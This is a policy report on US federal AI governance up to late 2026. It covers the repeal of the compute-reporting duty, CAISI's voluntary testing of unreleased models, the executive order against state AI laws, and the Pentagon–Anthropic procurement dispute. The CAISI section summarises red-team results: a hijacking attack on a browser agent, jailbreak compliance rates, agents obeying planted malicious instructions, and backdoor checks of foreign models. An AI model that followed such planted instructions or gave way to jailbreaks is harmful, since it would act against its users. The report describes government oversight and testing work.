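In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order, which it called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. Trump did so within hours of taking office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. This ended the reporting requirement, and Trump did not have to show that the reports had been useless or expensive.

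Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. It did not require developers to report to the government. Agencies had to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The Office of Management and Budget had 60 days to revise its instructions to agencies on using and buying AI.

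Executive Order 14179 told officials to review the work done under the 2023 order item by item rather than cancelling it all at once, which let them keep what they found useful.

### Models above the threshold

For most of the time the order was in force, no publicly known general-purpose model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the order's reporting threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the revocation, and Epoch AI estimated that its training took several times 10^26 operations. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days later, and Epoch AI considered it likely to have exceeded the threshold too. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so Epoch AI estimates it from evidence such as the number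 of chips and the length of training.

The reporting duty applied to at least one developer before it ended, because it covered plans. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced in early January 2025 that Grok 3's main training was complete. The training therefore took place while Biden's order was in force, and xAI should have reported it, along with the cluster of about 100,000 H100 chips it had switched on in 2024. It is not publicly known whether the company did so.

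The revocation came before Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 reached customers, so xAI and OpenAI no longer had to complete the later part of the section 4.2 process, which was to send the government their red-team results and describe what they had done in response. The requirement ended at about the time the first models large enough to trigger it came out.

### What outlived the order

Some of the work survived the repeal because agencies had already finished it. In July 2024, NIST had published a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, as a companion to its existing AI Risk Management Framework. Congress had called for that framework in a 2020 statute, so NIST could keep and revise both documents without Biden's order. There was also less to repeal because both documents were voluntary for developers.

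Rules on the government's own use of AI lasted in a different form. A separate 2020 statute requires the Office of Management and Budget to give agencies guidance on AI, so the office could not cancel Biden's version without replacing it. In April 2025 it issued new guidance that did more to encourage rapid adoption but still required minimum safeguards for high-impact uses.

Biden had also used research funding to reduce the risk of biological weapons. An AI model might help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person would still need physical genetic material, which laboratories commonly order from commercial suppliers. The Biden administration therefore told the White House science office to write standards for screening orders and customers, and told agencies that fund life-sciences research to make grant recipients buy from suppliers that followed the standards. The agencies had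 their own authority over grants, so the standards did not depend entirely on the executive order. In May 2025 Trump told the science office to revise or replace the standards and called for stronger enforcement.

Trump had already ordered the Commerce Department to develop identity checks for foreign cloud customers in Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. Revoking Biden's order removed the instruction about reporting training runs but left the earlier order in place. The department had proposed a rule covering both the identity checks and the reporting in January 2024, but that too was unfinished when Biden left office.

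In September 2025, California adopted the 10^26 threshold to define frontier models in a safety and transparency statute, which a president cannot revoke. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, continued after the repeal because its testing did not depend on section 4.2.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that certain tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump had repealed. But Trump's order relies on voluntary cooperation, whereas Biden's made developers report to the government.

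### Whether a president could bring the duty back

A president could restore the reporting duty by signing a new order, provided that the Defense Production Act was in force. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but it lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in autumn 2025.

Congress most recently extended the act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, in a government funding bill that Trump signed on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. As of 4 December 2026, the act is in force but will expire in a week unless Congress extends it again.

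The Congressional Research Service lists four sections of the act that do not expire. They include the section on voluntary agreements between the government and industry, but not section 705, which gives the power to collect information. If Congress misses the deadline, a president could still use the act to seek developers' cooperation, but not to make them report.

A temporary extension or a multi-year renewal seems more likely than a long lapse. Government funding runs out on the same day, and The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another temporary extension, possibly into January or March 2027, as one of the main options for Congress. The House committee's bill would renew the act until 30 September 2031, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill's limits on the power over contracts would not settle whether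 a president may demand regular safety reports from AI developers.

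## Government testing of unreleased models by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a small office in the Commerce Department examine their models before release, and three more developers followed in 2026. The agreements let officials run tests themselves, while Biden's reporting duty only let them read developers' accounts of their own tests. The government's testing has never had its own statute, but it continued after the change of president and has outlasted the reporting duty, which was based on a statute and lasted about a year.

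### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) and placed it inside NIST. Congress had already given NIST general authority to study measurement and do research with companies, so the department did not need a new law to open the institute or sign agreements with developers.

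On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that others had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The new name dropped "Safety", and the list of risks got shorter. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits bias, which companies had promised to test for in July 2023, and a model's ability to copy itself, although "such as" leaves officials room to test for the latter.

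Lutnick also gave CAISI the job of comparing American models with those of adversaries and checking foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) and signs of foreign influence. The office would also represent the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

Much of the daily work stayed the same. The Commerce Department kept CAISI inside NIST and told it to keep making voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for national security risks and writing guidelines on AI security. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the result as the institute's core mission under a new name. That seems right for the testing of American models, where the change was mainly in which risks officials would prioritize.

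By October 2026 the office had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which fits Trump's September order on official vocabulary.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. Each would also work with the institute on research into how to measure and reduce a model's dangers, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

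On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the changes to Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan, but does not list the terms that changed. One visible difference is that the 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's 2025 statement put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations.

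Meta, one of the original signatories of the 2023 pledge, was not among the five developers.

### How an evaluation works

In late 2024 OpenAI gave the AI Safety Institute early access to o1, a model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. The institute tested it with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, and the two published a joint report in December, the month OpenAI released the full model.

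NIST reports that developers frequently give government testers models with some or all of their safeguards removed. This lets testers measure what a model is able to do. A released model will usually refuse to help with a cyberattack, but the refusal does not show whether the model could carry out the attack for someone who got past its safeguards, or who stole the weights and trained the refusals away. Testers can then separately try to break the safeguards on the ordinary version.

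The testers examined o1's abilities in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. The American cybersecurity test used 40 publicly available challenges. In a typical challenge of this kind, the model can run commands on a computer and must exploit a software flaw to find hidden text. The o1 model solved 18 challenges (45 per cent), while the best of the earlier models used for comparison solved 14 (35 per cent). It solved every challenge that any of the earlier models had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had solved.

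In another test, o1 had to improve a machine learning model's quality or speed. On a scale from zero (no improvement) to 100 per cent (the best that humans had achieved), o1 averaged 48 per cent, against 49 per cent for the best earlier model.

o1 looked somewhat better at hacking than its predecessors and no better at AI research. The hacking result depends on a lead of four challenges, though. The challenges were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data. The testers called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. A low score in a short test is also weaker evidence than a high one, because better tools or more attempts might have revealed abilities the testers missed.

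NIST's staff cannot judge every danger, because assessing whether an answer about a pathogen or a nuclear device would help an attacker takes specialist knowledge, some of it classified. CAISI therefore convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), through which experts from across government can join evaluations and comment on them. When the taskforce started in November 2024, its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department's national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, also took part.

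The developer gets the testers' findings and decides what to do about them. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker could combine these flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent to take over the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, but no agreement gave CAISI the power to require this.

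Agents like this are harder to test than chatbots. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026), the Associated Press quoted Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents. He said that if an agent has to book a flight, older methods check only whether it booked the right one. A tester who does not look at every step could miss a serious mistake along the way. According to Kapoor, there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

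### What CAISI has published

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many took place before release, and its wording also covers evaluations after release, so the total cannot be read as a count of pre-release evaluations.

CAISI does not need an agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, a later version called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks covering ability and security.

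The largest differences were in security. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The best DeepSeek model also solved over 20 per cent fewer software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best American one.

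These results are useful to a company choosing a model. They also suited the administration, and Lutnick presented them as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The results could still be accurate, but readers would have more reason to trust them if CAISI published equally critical reports on American models.

### No power to insist

A developer can release a model even if CAISI tells it the model is dangerous. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, as the AI news publication Transformer pointed out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026). When the government intervened against releases in June 2026, through export controls on Anthropic's models and a request to OpenAI, CAISI played a marginal role. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence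 on the decision.

Its budget is small too. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the figure at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Britain's institute has six to eight times as much money, depending on the figure used, and more than three times the staff.

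Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told Congress in July that CAISI could use more resources because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI has still attracted some of them, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment (making models do what people intend).

The shortage may already affect results. Transformer noted that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This evidence is not conclusive, because CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not publish or that officials had classified.

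Because no statute establishes CAISI, a commerce secretary can rename it, change its mandate or close it without asking Congress. H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish it in law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. According to FedScoop, Obernolte told Kratsios at the July hearing that the work would eventually need closer to $100 million. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not give it the power to stop a model's release.

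### The removal of Collin Burns and the deleted announcement

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. The White House forced him out four days after he started. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

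The Commerce Department gave a milder account. An official told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still in the process of joining when the department changed its plans. It chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The two accounts differ on whether Burns had taken up the job and who made the decision. But several news organisations reported that the White House intervened, and the department's account does not explain why it changed its mind so quickly.

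CAISI's announcement of the Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreements was also taken down soon after it was posted. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished an executive order on frontier models. The Journal's article also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Commerce Department gave no explanation. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and two sources told Transformer in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models.

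The next instruction changed CAISI's work more. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the new order into effect. That order chose the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, rather than CAISI, to lead model assessments (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some officials complained that a new group would duplicate CAISI's work.

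Fall resigned in July after about three months. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head while keeping his other job. That month the White House also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, but did not name CAISI among the agencies developing it, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

### Whether voluntary access is good enough

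Speed is one reason to prefer agreements to a legal duty. The Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule in September 2024 and never finalized it, while the institute had tested two companies' models by the end of that year. Agreements are also easier to revise when models change, and NIST said it drafted the 2026 versions with that flexibility in mind.

Developers may also be more candid with testers who cannot punish them. A company that gives them a model without safeguards shows the government the worst the model can do. If the same officials could fine the company or block its product, its lawyers would probably tell it to provide only what the law required. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT Agent supports this, since the company got a free security test and could fix the flaws before describing them in public.

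OpenAI has asked the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility. The company may value the testing, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised CAISI's technical skill. It may also prefer to deal with a civilian office that has no enforcement powers. AI analysts told the Wall Street Journal, in the article carried by the Hindustan Times, that companies might have to rethink their release plans if they feared national security officials would slow them down.

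Goodwill may run out when it matters most. A developer racing a competitor could offer access for two days instead of two weeks, or withhold the version with its safeguards removed. CAISI could complain, but it could not demand more. Outsiders might never find out, because the extent and length of each company's access are not public. Private evaluators have the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent testing firms, but they can limit those firms' access or stop using them, the Associated Press noted. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role is left for government testing if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

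No developer is publicly known to have withdrawn from its agreement. In 2026 the known disruptions came from the government, which pushed out a director, deleted an announcement and stopped the reports. A statute compelling companies to provide access would not have prevented any of these disruptions. CAISI would also have needed legal protection for its leadership and its right to publish.

### CAISI in late 2026

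In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by The Information. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI.

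Two former officials told the Associated Press that by 8 November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI still had no permanent director. It also had not resumed publishing, although members of Congress had been asking why since August.

Some people think the move could help the office, which had little say over the releases of June 2026, gain influence and perhaps money by working closer to the president. Others fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry or the administration. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

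Even when CAISI doesn't publish its reports, developers and officials can act on what it tells them in private. But while the reports stay secret, outsiders can't check whether a developer fixed the problems CAISI found, or whether the White House took them into account.

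## The attempt to override state AI laws by executive order

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court, withhold money from states that had them, and look for federal rules that might displace them. In the earlier cases the White House wanted something from developers, but this time it tried to free them from duties that states had imposed. Congress has passed no AI safety statute, so the main binding safety duties on American developers come from states.

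### The state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's repealed order. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

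New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but its deadline for reporting serious incidents is 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier-model law, SB 315.

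Much of California's SB 53 resembles what developers had promised at the Seoul summit in 2024, but the state can fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework. The outside audits that six companies promised in September 2026, by contrast, are voluntary. The law does not require developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

Federal law overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room to add their own rules. A state law is also preempted if a company cannot obey both it and a federal law, or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the power Congress has delegated to it.

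A president's order does not override state laws by itself. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules, even to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Within days of Trump's AI order, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

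Trump's order calls for a national standard made with Congress and, until one exists, assigns tasks to agencies. The law firm briefing *March 2026*, published by Mondaq (2026), told companies that the order did not invalidate any state law. It could have an effect only if a court was willing to strike a law down, a state could not afford to lose a grant, or an agency had the right delegated power.

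### The list of "onerous" laws and the broadband money

The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. Trump relied on a statute about the department's role in communications policy, which lets the department study and advise but not cancel state laws. But the Justice Department could sue over the listed laws, and states could lose money for having them.

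Trump required the list to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", a description aimed at Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The list also had to include laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. This second category could cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which rely mostly on disclosure. The Mondaq briefing named both as possible targets.

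The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, for which Congress provided $42.45 billion in 2021. About $21 billion remained after states planned their new networks. Trump told the department to bar states with listed laws from these "non-deployment" funds, which can pay for uses such as job training and telehealth. New Hampshire, for example, received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left for other uses, as Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

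Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, and agencies can too if Congress authorises it. Courts also expect a condition to be clear and to have some connection to the grant's purpose. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) that the government has limited power to change the terms of a programme Congress created. *San Francisco v. Trump*, the 2018 ruling on cities' immigration policies, supports his argument.

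Trump seems to have expected the objection, because he told the department to explain how differing state AI laws threatened broadband projects. That is hard to argue about SB 53, since a developer's plan for catastrophic risks has little to do with laying cable in rural California. The order also limits the ban to what federal law allows, which may be very little.

Trump also told agencies to consider adding a condition to their other discretionary grants. A state would have to have no conflicting AI law, or sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant lasted. If a state signed, its law would stay on the books, but developers could ignore it until the grant ended.

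The department had published neither the list nor the broadband conditions by April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*. That month Commerce Secretary Lutnick told senators to expect guidance on the money within a couple of months. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that in June Arielle Roth, the official in charge, promised it "this summer". On 3 September her agency released part of the money for more construction but postponed the rest of the guidance, including which states would lose funding over their AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). That guidance was still unpublished on 30 September, when Keith reported that six senators, including two Republicans, had written to demand it.

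Without those rules, the department had no published basis for disqualifying a state. The delay held up the money for every state, including those that had not regulated AI.

### What the FCC and FTC could do

Trump gave assignments to the chairmen of two independent regulators, a group Biden had left out of his instructions in 2023. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It had to open the proceeding within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list, so any delay in the list would also push back the FCC's deadline.

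A valid FCC regulation could weaken SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than anything else in the order, because it could replace their reporting duties. But the FCC gets its authority from statutes on communication by wire and radio, and Congress has not expressly given it power over AI models. The commission lost a similar dispute in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), when a federal appeals court found that no statute gave it the power to stop states from making their own net neutrality rules, which require internet providers to treat traffic equally.

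The FTC's assignment was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that change a model's "truthful outputs". It missed the March deadline too, then voted 2 to 0 in July to seek comments on a proposed statement. The theory runs as follows:

1. Consumers expect an AI system to pursue accuracy and the goals they give it.
2. A state makes developers liable for discriminatory results, so a developer quietly adjusts its model's answers to reduce that risk.
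3. Customers who do not know about the adjustment are deceived, which breaks federal law.
4. A state cannot require a company to break federal law, so the state law gives way.

In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The argument is weak because it depends on developers adjusting their AI to comply with state law without telling customers. Arnold & Porter noted in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) that a developer that discloses the adjustment can obey both governments. The firm thought the FTC might answer that state laws still obstruct the federal purpose because they push developers towards changes that are hard to disclose fully.

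The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) argued that the agency cannot displace state laws when Congress has not done so, and that judging whether AI outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. The FTC had not adopted a final version by early September, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*. Even a final version would not bind a court, and it would be of little use against SB 53, which does not require developers to change a model's answers.

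### The Justice Department goes to court

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, within the 30 days Trump's order allowed. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department could already sue states in federal court, so the order made these cases a priority and assigned staff to them but gave the department no new power. If the department wins a case, a judge can bar the state from enforcing its law.

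The task force had filed no lawsuits by March. The Justice Department made its first constitutional challenge in an AI case on 24 April, when it joined a suit that xAI had brought against Colorado two weeks earlier. The Colorado law, due to take effect on 30 June, required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI argued that the law violated free speech and burdened interstate commerce, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The Justice Department instead alleged that the law violated equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to guard against unintended discriminatory effects but still let them use AI to increase diversity, as CNA reported in *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI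 challenge to Colorado tech law*.

Colorado changed the law before any judge ruled. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration thus got some of what it wanted without winning the case, though the lawsuit may not have been the only reason. Polis had signed the original law reluctantly in 2024 and worried that it would drive technology companies away, according to Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle as diversity fight heats up*. The FTC was still objecting to the revised law in July.

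In August the department also supported xAI against Minnesota, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The state had banned the use of AI to turn real people's pictures into sexual images, with civil penalties of up to $500,000, and xAI claimed that the ban violated the First Amendment. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, finding that xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit, federal judge rules*. On 2 October an appeals court paused the ban during xAI's appeal in an unexplained one-sentence order, as CBS News reported in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

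The appeals court gave no reasons for its order, so other states can learn little from it about their own laws. Neither case concerned a law on catastrophic risk, and neither produced a ruling that federal law preempts state AI laws.

### Whether state AI laws burden interstate commerce

In his order, Trump also accuses states of regulating beyond their borders, an argument that relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce even when Congress has not acted. Courts usually strike down state laws that favour local businesses over outsiders. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they can also strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

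In the Colorado case, xAI relied on both the *Pike* test and the law's reach. It complained that the law covered any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it. But the Supreme Court had made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Court let the ban stand and refused to strike down a law merely because it changes what businesses do elsewhere.

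The administration could reply that software is different because a developer generally trains one model for the whole country, so a state that makes it change the model changes what people get in the other 49. This is a fair argument against Colorado's original law but a weaker one against SB 53, since a developer can write one safety framework and publish it everywhere. SB 53 also does not obviously favour local firms, because it applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in California.

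The First Amendment is probably the greater threat to SB 53. States can generally require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), however, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. A developer might argue that its opinions on catastrophic risk are just as contested. California would answer that it only requires a company to disclose procedures the company chose itself.

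### What the states did next

The White House also applied pressure without going to court. In February, its intergovernmental affairs office sent a memo opposing Utah's HB 286, which would require frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The memo called it "an unfixable bill" but gave no legal reason, Roll Call reported. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, had already said that a national framework should come through Congress and that states should be free to protect their people until it did. Roll Call suggested that lawmakers aligned with the administration might take its threats more seriously than others would.

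Most of the evidence suggests that states kept regulating AI. In 2025, 38 of them had adopted more than 100 AI laws, according to Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation*. Six months after Trump's order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that states were increasingly regulating AI, with bills on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and catastrophe prevention. The bills were narrower than earlier attempts, which Levy attributed to governors who had vetoed or derailed broad measures as too hard on the industry, so the order was at most one reason for the change.

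The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said on 1 December that state AI regulation was still expanding and attracting interest from both parties (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). States can also use existing laws. In October, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, each in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

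### One national standard or fifty

There is a reasonable case for a single national standard. AI models reach every state at once, and many of the disasters that safety laws are meant to prevent would too. Complying with fifty sets of definitions and deadlines also costs money and doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Trump's order emphasises the burden on start-ups, but that concern applies better to laws on hiring or chatbots than to SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall only on companies earning more than $500 million a year.

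The states' best reply is that Congress has not enacted a standard to replace theirs. If a court struck down SB 53, California's developers would have no equivalent federal duty. Congress left preemption of state AI laws out of two bills in 2025, one of them after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The legislative framework that the White House published on 20 March 2026 was four pages long, and Axios considered it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan.

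Members of Congress have since tried to combine preemption with federal duties. A bipartisan draft from June would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks while barring state laws on model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would preserve general laws such as consumer protection laws.

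Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Trahan wants to rewrite the bill so that federal law sets a minimum level of protection in every state. States could keep any law that protects people more, though someone would have to decide which laws qualify. Developers could still face different rules in each state, which Trump's order was meant to prevent.

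## Federal purchasing as leverage in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The federal government can also influence developers by setting conditions they must accept to win its contracts. The Trump administration first used this power to demand politically neutral chatbots. In 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude without restrictions, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and his defence secretary told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

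### The "woke AI" order and what a vendor must show

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to ensure that any large language models they buy, the systems behind chatbots, follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

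The Office of Management and Budget turned these principles into buying instructions on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. A vendor has to provide at least:

- an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer built and tested it;
- guidance for the people who will use it;
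- a way for those people to report answers that breach the two principles.

An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user types anything), but it should avoid demanding the model's weights. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

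Most of this is disclosure, and it overlaps with the public reporting that companies promised in July 2023, but a vendor now loses a sale if it refuses. The two principles are about accuracy and political slant, so they do not require anyone to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The order also sets no measure of neutrality, which leaves much to the buying agency's judgement.

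Trump's order allowed exceptions for national security systems, and the Pentagon wrote its own terms for AI suppliers.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out a history that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

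Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the policy, so these limits existed only in the contract.

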